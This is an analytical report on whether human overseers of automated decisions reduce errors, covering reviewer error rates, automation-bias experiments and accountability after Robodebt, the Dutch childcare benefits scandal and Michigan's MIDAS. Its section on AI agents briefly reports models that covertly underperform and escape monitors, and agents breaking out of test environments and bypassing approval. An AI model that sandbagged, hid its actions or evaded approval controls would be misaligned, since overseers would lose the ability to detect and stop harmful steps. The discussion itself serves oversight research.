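These rules specify the overseer's place in the process, and often their training and powers. None clearly requires the deployer to show that the overseer improves decisions. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they also rely on human oversight without evidence that it works.

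The July amendment relaxed the AI Act's general duty on staff knowledge. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge. According to Lewis Silkin, this means in practice keeping records of training but not certifying each person's competence. Deployers of high-risk systems still have the stricter duty in Article 26. But even thoroughly trained bank officers could approve every refusal the system suggested. The American memorandum comes a little closer to measuring performance, since it requires agencies to assess the people who operate high-impact AI as well as train them. It does not require the assessment to compare decisions made with and without those people.

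Lena's bank could run such a test fairly cheaply by adding 100 old applications to a month's refusals. Fifty would contain known errors, such as a paid bill recorded as unpaid, and the other 50 would be ones the bank had rightly refused. The review would be worth having if the officers corrected 40 of the errors and overturned two of the sound refusals. If they corrected three and overturned six, the review would be making the bank's decisions worse.

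There are reasons why legislators have not required deployers to test whether their human reviewers help. A small employer that screens 30 job applicants a year would have too few cases to learn anything. In many decisions, nobody can know for certain what the right answer was. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A test would also measure only the mistakes its designers thought to include. These difficulties justify exempting small deployers and testing mainly for factual errors, but they do not justify letting a large bank or a benefits agency assume that its reviewers help.

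The EU could add such a test without another law. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and the technical standards that developers are waiting for could require evidence from trials with real overseers. The standards bodies now have until December 2027 to include that requirement.

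## Whether human overseers catch machine errors

A person who reviews a machine's decisions can correct its errors, but can also replace correct decisions with wrong ones. For yes-or-no decisions, three rates determine whether the review helps:

- *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides.

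If a machine gets a share *e* of decisions wrong, and the overseer corrects a share *d* of those errors but wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct decisions, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. The first term is the rate of machine errors the overseer misses, and the second is the rate of errors the overseer adds.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides only 3% of the correct decisions. Of the 500 errors, the reviewer corrects 200 and misses 300. The reviewer also introduces 285 new errors by overriding correct decisions, which brings the total to 585, 85 more than without review.

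This happens even though the reviewer leaves 97% of the correct decisions alone, because correct decisions are much more common than wrong ones. Review reduces errors only if *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a 5% error rate, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. This reviewer is only about 13 times as likely. The reviewers in Huq's argument about appeals fail the same test, although they correct 80% of the wrong refusals.

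| System's error rate (*e*) | *d*/*f* must exceed | If *d* is 40%, *f* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 25% | 3 | 13.3% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

A more accurate system is harder for a reviewer to improve on. A reviewer who overrides at random is as likely to override a correct output as a wrong one, so they help only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

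The formula counts all errors equally, which may not be what an agency wants. If the agency reviews only refusals and considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as an undeserved payment, the threshold halves from 19 to 9.5. The reviewer in the example would then do more good than harm.

### Recent experiments

Many experiments measure how often people accept wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, also measured how often people reject correct advice. Their participants, 240 adults in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs and specifications, along with advice from an AI system that was wrong about a quarter of the cars. Three independent experts had set the correct answers.

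Participants overrode about 39% of the AI's wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. They were 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice, but to make fewer errors than the AI, they needed to be more than three times as likely. Their final error rate was about 36%, higher than if they had followed the AI every time.

Some participants also saw explanations, or the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Neither helped people tell when the advice was wrong. With the separate assessments, they accepted more of the correct advice (75% instead of 70%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (36% instead of 42%). Even the group that saw everything got 67% of the cars right, compared with 75% for the AI alone. The participants were amateurs who were paid a fixed amount, and a car dealer with money at stake might have done better.

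Wrong AI advice misleads trained professionals too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI, and all could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with about 91% in the other group.

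But these physicians must have caught many of the errors. If they did as well as the other group on the three sound cases, they got about 62% of the flawed ones right. With 62% as *d* and the other group's 9.5% failure rate as *f*, the ratio *d*/*f* is 6.5. At that ratio, review reduces errors if the AI is wrong in more than about 13% of cases. This is a rough estimate from a small trial, but it suggests that the same doctors could improve a mediocre system's results but worsen a very good one's.

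People who are good at resisting wrong advice from an AI may also be more likely to reject correct advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) covers non-experts doing an art task and professionals doing a dermatology task. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% in art and from 51% to 44% in dermatology. When the professionals were right at first and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% in the art task. But when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art task. The tasks were too different to show that expertise caused these gaps. Within the art task, however, the people who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. General suspicion of a machine leads people to reject more of its correct advice as well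 as more of its wrong advice, so it may not reduce errors.

If there are more than two possible answers, an overseer who rejects a wrong one must still find the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 29% of the time.

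### Recruiters and lenders in Italy and Germany

Legislators also expect overseers to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, and published its full report in January 2025. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the design in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending, and earned more for picking someone who had performed well or repaid a lot.

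A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. They showed no gender preference when they used the fair system, but favoured men when they used the generic one. The fair system did not remove their bias about nationality.

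Human oversight therefore did not prevent discrimination, though it probably reduced it. With both systems, the professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI's grades clearly differed. The generic system would presumably have favoured men more if it had decided alone. But the professionals earned no more than colleagues without AI, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either system.

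The payments may have encouraged discrimination, because professionals could earn more from an unfair choice than from a fair one. Many real employers create a similar incentive. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

### What earlier studies found

Researchers have known about these problems for decades. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

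Experience only partly protects overseers from being misled by machine errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. Advice this bad would be unusual in a hospital, so the study is better evidence of how doctors respond to errors than of how often patients would suffer from them.

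American bail judges had nearly the opposite problem. Many courts gave them a program's estimate of the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime if released. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several places that judges often overrode recommendations to release people, and that they made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. Judges may know of threats that the program missed, but this is unlikely to explain a racial gap in several jurisdictions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges at first adjusted their decisions to the program's recommendations but later drifted back toward their old practice. Evaluators who stopped after a few months could have mistaken the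 early change for a lasting one.

Letting people adjust a system's output can make them more willing to use it but reduce accuracy. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in an online prediction experiment with 292 people, published in 2024. Participants were 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm over an equally accurate human adviser if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was far off, and overall accuracy fell.

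Also in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone was better. This matches the formula and implies that human review will become harmful in more tasks as AI improves, unless the reviewers' work changes too.

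Green checked 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines on government algorithms against the evidence available by 2022. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised an official's discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe while shifting the blame for failures from agency heads and suppliers to front-line staff.

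Green illustrates the second conclusion with the Detroit police, who arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, an officer who rejected every match would nearly always be right, and the obvious remedy is to stop using the system. Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require agencies to justify each system publicly and obtain approval before using it.

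### Overseers who caught errors

Green's first conclusion fairly summarizes most of the evidence, but he mentions an important exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-protection hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county later found that a technical fault had put wrong data into some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

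The workers often acted as if they knew the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. The highest scores came with an instruction to investigate, which workers could disregard only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all reports with this instruction and 57% of those that received it by mistake.

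The workers rejected 43% of the mistaken instructions, but also many of the correct ones. Rejecting a correct score was not necessarily an error, because risk is only one reason to investigate. The study also compares the decisions with a corrected score, not with what happened to the children. There is some evidence that the workers chose well. In the 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

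The workers could do this only because they had information that the faulty score left out. They knew what the caller had reported and could open the county's records, which were correct even where the score had used wrong data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed.

Two randomised trials also support combining scores with human judgement in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers in a Colorado county, with a sample of 4,681. When a team could consult a risk score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk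 received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

Both trials compared people who had a score with people who did not. They are good evidence that the tool improved the workers' decisions, but they did not test whether workers using the tool made better decisions than the tool would have alone. Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool would have alone, and treated Hispanic and low-income families more fairly. This is plausible, because the algorithm used only past welfare records, while the teams also knew the current allegation and could ask whether a visit would help. But this conclusion depends on more assumptions than the result about injuries does.

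Doctors can also be good overseers in their own field. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI. They usually identified the hallucinations, and they made fewer errors overall with the AI than without it. However, the 6.5% comes from their own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they overlooked.

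### What useful review requires

Overseers have little basis for telling a system's errors from its correct outputs unless they have information that the system did not use or got wrong. In Allegheny, that information was the call and the original records. In Ana's benefit claim, it would be the tenants' association's accounts. An explanation from the system is a poor substitute because it comes from the same source as the error.

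Overseers also need to form their own judgement before the system influences it. The EDPS describes radiology departments that encourage doctors to make an initial assessment before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

People check less when checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Employers can also discourage checking through the targets they set. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, many employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

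An organisation can give reviewers more time per case by sending them only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the program with 500 errors in 10,000 decisions can identify 1,000 doubtful ones that contain 300 of the errors. The error rate among these is 30%, so *d*/*f* only has to exceed 2.3 for review to reduce the number of errors. The same reviewer, with a *d* of 40% and an *f* of 3%, would correct 120 errors and add 21, leaving 401 errors instead of the 585 left by reviewing everything. They would also have ten times as long for each case, so they might do better. This works only if the program can identify its doubtful cases, and it may assign high confidence to a wrong decision about someone like Ana.

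Reviewers need the authority to refuse a decision, because a reviewer who cannot change it has a *d* of zero. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could formally override the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Reviewers also need permission to be unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. An organisation could let reviewers pass difficult cases to colleagues and count that as good work.

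Without feedback, overseers may never learn how far to trust a system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on an adviser only if they learned the correct answers. Without those answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. Lenders get no such feedback on the applicants they refuse, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack. Incentives may also help, because people in the "I don't know" experiments overrode the AI more often when they were rewarded for accuracy.

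### Measuring the overseer

The number of overrides does not show whether reviewers catch errors. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Suppose a similar program is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases and officers override 500, so that they also follow it 95% of the time. If they override exactly the wrong ones, no errors remain. If they choose at random, on average they correct 25 errors and add 475, leaving 950.

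Planted cases with known answers can measure both rates, as in the test proposed for Lena's bank. Airports already use a similar method, in which software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed one. This keeps screeners alert during long periods without a real threat.

Measuring *f* takes many cases. If the machine errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 40% of those errors (*d*), review helps only if they wrongly override fewer than 2.1% of sound decisions (*f*). To be 95% confident that a reviewer meets that threshold, a tester would need to see them handle about 140 sound cases without a wrong override. Several reviewers could share those cases if the organisation only wants to know whether its review works on average. Planted errors should also be fairly rare, because a reviewer who finds one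 in every other case will become more suspicious than usual, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch.

### When AI agents act faster than people can read

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of human oversight assume a system that gives a person one output to judge. If an agent instead takes 3,000 steps overnight, a person who spends ten seconds on each needs more than eight hours to check them all. If only one step is harmful, a person who checks a random 150 has a 5% chance of seeing it. Steps that look harmless separately can also cause harm together, such as when an agent copies customer records to a temporary folder and later makes that folder public.

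There is little direct evidence on how well people oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, finds that most research on oversight either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. The values of *d* and *f* from judging car prices may not apply to someone supervising a team of coding agents.

Overseers may also get worse at catching errors over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. A programmer who approves code for two years without writing any may no longer notice a subtle fault. The paper recommends letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's output, so that they can still practise working alone. The concern is reasonable, but hour-long experiments cannot test it.

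A common solution is to have another AI system read every step and refer suspicious ones to a person. Suppose agents take a million steps in a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful steps and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The person then receives nine harmful steps and about 1,000 false alarms. If the person recognises 60% of the harmful steps, together they stop five or six of the ten.

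If the person also blocks 5% of the false alarms, they stop about 50 harmless steps, so the review adds far more errors than it removes. It can still be worthwhile, because blocking a harmless step may waste a few minutes, while a harmful step may destroy a database. In this example, the review is worthwhile if letting a harmful step through does more than about nine times as much damage as blocking a harmless one.

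AI monitors can make human reviewers more accurate. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT about six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings by three AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both aids, the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the traffic light.

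ChatGPT was not trying to hide those errors, and a monitor may do much worse against a system that conceals its actions. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models. A monitor from a different developer may help, since two versions of the same model are likely to overlook the same things. A deployer can test the monitor and the person together by planting harmful steps in an agent's records and counting how many they catch between them.

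People can also focus on irreversible steps, such as payments, deletions and publication. If only 20 of an agent's 3,000 steps are irreversible, a person who approves each of them in advance has 24 minutes per step in an eight-hour day. But engineers have to identify those steps beforehand and prevent the agent from bypassing approval, which is difficult with agents that have already broken out of test environments.

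## Who answers when an automated decision goes wrong

Even well-trained overseers miss some errors, and somebody then has to explain the decision, answer for it and put it right. Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan all had to do this after their benefit systems wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud. Each government ran and controlled its own system. Taxpayers eventually covered most of the cost in all three places, and very few officials suffered any penalty.

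### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt program looked for people who had received too much in benefits. A person's entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the program divided their annual income from tax records evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported at the time.

Suppose Mia earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. She correctly reported that she was earning nothing. Robodebt would have spread her wages over all 26 fortnights and calculated a debt as if she had failed to report A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Mia would have had to prove that she had earned nothing in that period, perhaps with payslips that were years old. If she did not, the department could have deducted the supposed debt from her benefits or tax refund, or taken it from her bank account.

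According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the Robodebt letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. People could therefore hardly contest it. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

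The government also ignored legal warnings and tribunal decisions. In late 2014 lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be lawful, and a memo to ministers in February 2015 said that legislation would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Tribunals later rejected debts calculated by averaging in many cases, but the department kept using the method.

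Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement. Some people killed themselves after receiving a demand, and the settlement covers relatives who became mentally ill because of such a death.

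Complaints and press reports had made the problems widely known by early 2017, but the program ended only after claimants went to court. The government refunded the money and agreed to pay another A$112 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) approved that settlement and found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the program was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers, who used them to argue that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The government then agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more.

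Of that sum, A$475 million is compensation. If all of the roughly 125,000 people who registered are eligible, they will get an average of about A$3,500 each after the lawsuit's funder takes A$35 million. People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individual ones to begin only in mid-2028. Ministers had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

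Efforts to hold individuals responsible achieved much less. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. An inspector found that the anti-corruption commission's head had ties to one of the six and had not properly stepped aside, as Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports, and the commission had to reconsider. It eventually found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that it did not refer either to prosecutors because a criminal court could not hear their key admissions.

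The anti-corruption body cleared Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*, he responded that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. The Royal Commission had concluded that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled", because he knew of the earlier legal warning and did not ask why it had disappeared. Both findings can be right, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt. But Australian law has no penalty for such a failure, and voters did not learn the details until Morrison had lost office.

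### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax service paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had qualified. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the model's output did not include the reasons for a high score.

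People then made the consequences far worse. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax service often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €12,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €12,000. Officials also refused payment plans to many parents they suspected of acting deliberately. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the rule requiring full repayment until October 2019.

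In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax service, wrote a memo warning that the service had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on it. The parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax service.

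Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. Her organisation had assessed more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025, and every parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000. These parents received about €40,400 on average, and payments totalled just over €1.7 billion, according to Eerste Kamer (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch Senate. The average and total imply about 42,000 recognised parents. The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, because it also pays for debt relief, help for children and a great deal of administration. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the eventual budget at nearly €12 billion.

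Money cannot repair all of the harm. Some of the parents' children went into care, and in September 2026 the government was still reporting to parliament on help for them (1848.nl, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, 2026).

Many parents are also waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a home or business. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen reports more than 20,000 of these claims, expects about 26,000, and admits that the system was too slow to comply with the law. One foundation had about 7,250 of the claims in July and was closing about 300 a month in September, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At that rate it would need about two years, but the government's deadline is the end of 2027.

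### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's MIDAS system, which accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement, made a mistake much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by quarter, and from 2013 to 2015 MIDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in January and drew benefits in March might therefore appear to have hidden wages. The law added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, so a false finding that someone owed $3,000 could become a demand for $15,000.

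The agency had cut about a third of its staff when it introduced MIDAS, and many people who called to object could not reach anyone. Lawyers representing claimants noticed the pattern. A federal lawsuit in 2015 and a critical state audit the next year pushed the agency into the review that led to the 44,000 reversals.

Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 its Supreme Court ruled that people could also sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million. The state had moved the agency's director to another post in 2017, but no official had to pay damages. Reversing an accusation could not undo a bankruptcy or eviction that had resulted from it.

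### Two ways to lose responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would create a *responsibility gap*. People are responsible for an act only if they know the relevant facts and can control what happens. A machine that changes its own rules through experience may cause harm that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen or prevented. Nobody would then deserve blame for the harm.

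One reply is that people can be at fault for using an unpredictable machine at all. Owners of dangerous animals have to pay for the damage the animals do, even if nobody could have predicted the particular bite. A similar rule for machines would settle who owes compensation, but only partly who is to blame, because a careful official may have had good reason to expect the machine to work.

Robodebt and MIDAS do not fit Matthias's account. Both applied fixed arithmetic that was easy to check, and lawyers had warned about Robodebt's before the scheme began. The Dutch case fits a little better because the model learned from data and its users could not see how it produced its results. But people chose to use nationality as a factor and to demand the full year's benefit back. The responsibility gap explains hardly any of what happened in these three cases, though it may become a serious problem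 with AI agents, which can complete tasks in ways nobody considered.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, in which a person near an automated system takes the blame for its failure, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. She called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators at first put most of the blame on the operators, who thought a valve was closed. A light on the control panel had misled them, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

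The idea of a crumple zone does not fit Withnell and Wilson's relationship to Morrison. Elish was concerned with people who take the blame for something they could not control. Withnell and Wilson were senior officials, and the anti-corruption body found that they had intentionally misled others.

Elish's idea describes the claimants better than the staff. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan had all removed or sidelined the caseworkers who normally stood between the system and the public, so the person closest to the system was the accused claimant. Mia would have had to find the old payslips, and she would have looked like a cheat if she could not. Applying the idea to claimants stretches Elish's definition, because they do not operate the system, but they did take the blame for an error they had no power to correct.

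People mostly escaped responsibility in more ordinary ways. Officials hid the legal advice, managers ignored a memo, and each department relied on the other to object. Rules about who must know what, and who must act on it, could have dealt with most of these failures without a new theory of machines.

### What control commits a government to

A government that says it controls a system is claiming to have authority over it, to know what it does and to be able to change it. The government therefore cannot excuse a failure by saying that no law applied, that nobody knew what the system was doing or that nobody could intervene. That claim alone is enough to require a legal basis, a responsible official, tests, records and a way to stop the system.

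A dictator could meet all of those conditions and still owe nobody an explanation. The duties to inform, hear and compensate people depend on a further premise, that those who hold power over people must answer to them. Democratic governments accept this premise when they claim the final say over AI on the grounds that voters elected them. The ten commitments below follow from the two ideas together.

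| Commitment | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A law that permits the method | Robodebt had none for averaging | Months of legislative time |
| A named official who approves the system | Two Australian departments relied on each other | Cautious managers may avoid useful projects |
| A public register of systems | Dutch parents did not know that a model scored them | Some cheats learn what to avoid |
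| Assessment before use | MIDAS made false accusations from the start | Staff time and a later launch |
| Logs of data, rules and actions | Dutch records cannot show who suffered unfair treatment | Storage, and risks to privacy |
| Notice and reasons | Robodebt's letters left out the calculation | More calls and disputes |
| An appeal to someone who can change the result | Claimants could not correct errors in time | Reviewers' pay, and some wrong reversals |
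| Outside audit | Australian officials misled the Ombudsman | Scarce specialists |
| Compensation | Victims waited years for payment | Possibly billions |
| Power to switch the system off | Robodebt ran for more than two years after its faults were clear | Trained staff in reserve |

Stating the legal basis would have helped most in Australia. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that ministers receive any legal advice on that question with the proposal. The lawyers' warning could not then have disappeared between February and March 2015. This safeguard requires very little, but it would not have helped the Dutch parents, because their highest court accepted the harsh rule as lawful for years.

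A test on a few hundred old cases would have exposed the faulty arithmetic in Australia and Michigan. Officials could have compared the calculated debts with the real ones for people whose payslips they already held. Checking every debt would also have cost far less than the eventual bill. Spending three hours on each of the 433,000 people, at an assumed A$100 an hour, would have cost about A$130 million. Officials would have needed payslips, however, because reviewing only the averaged figure would have repeated the error.

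The need for logs is clearest in the Netherlands. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. It based this on postal records suggesting that the tax service had written to them before stopping their benefits. Palmen rejects the claim. She says officials can tell from the records that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied. To find out, they would have to repeat every assessment, which she refuses to do because it would frighten parents and delay the work. Her refusal is humane, but without those reassessments the government cannot prove that it paid the right people.

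An appeal does little good if the reviewer cannot decide the case. An April opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes a current Australian system whose decisions people can appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. If the system left out a fact that matters the first time, it will presumably do so again.

Compensation prevents fewer failures than one might hope because taxpayers, including the victims, pay for it, while the officials who chose the system do not. That is a reason to combine it with penalties for individuals who conceal what they know. The Royal Commission wanted the public service commissioner to be able to investigate and discipline former agency heads, who could otherwise avoid discipline by leaving their jobs. Harsh penalties for honest mistakes would be unwise because they would give officials more reason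 to hide those mistakes.

To be able to switch off an automated system, an agency needs enough trained staff to do the work by hand, as well as the legal power to stop using the system. Michigan had let so many of its staff go that it could not easily have returned to human decisions. Keeping enough staff, however, reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

### Approval before use

Green proposes to put the most important of these questions to an agency before it begins. Under his *institutional oversight*, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions has to pass two stages:

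1. **Justification.** The agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and shows that it is trustworthy and does not violate fundamental rights. If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must provide evidence that they can do so effectively and that the algorithm improves their decisions.
2. **Democratic approval.** The agency publishes its justification, and may not use the algorithm until the report has gone through public review and won approval.

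If an algorithm fails the first stage, an agency cannot justify using it by promising that a person will check it. This reverses the usual order, in which an agency installs a system, adds a reviewer and waits for complaints.

Robodebt is a hard test for the proposal because elected ministers approved it, though the document they approved concealed the method. Publishing a plain description of averaging would have made the difference, because any welfare lawyer who read it could have pointed out the legal problem. The second stage therefore works only if the agency has to publish how the system calculates its results, not just a summary of its aims.

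Delaying a better system harms people. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month, and a new system would reduce wrongful refusals from 8% to 5%. A six-month review would then lead to 1,800 more wrongful refusals, or 300 a month. Suppliers also update AI models every few months, so fully reviewing each version would leave agencies using old ones. A legislature could require full reviews only for new uses and major changes. In an emergency, it could let an agency use a system before the review, with permission that expires after, say, 90 days. Agencies would then argue that every change was minor, so an outside auditor should decide which changes are major.

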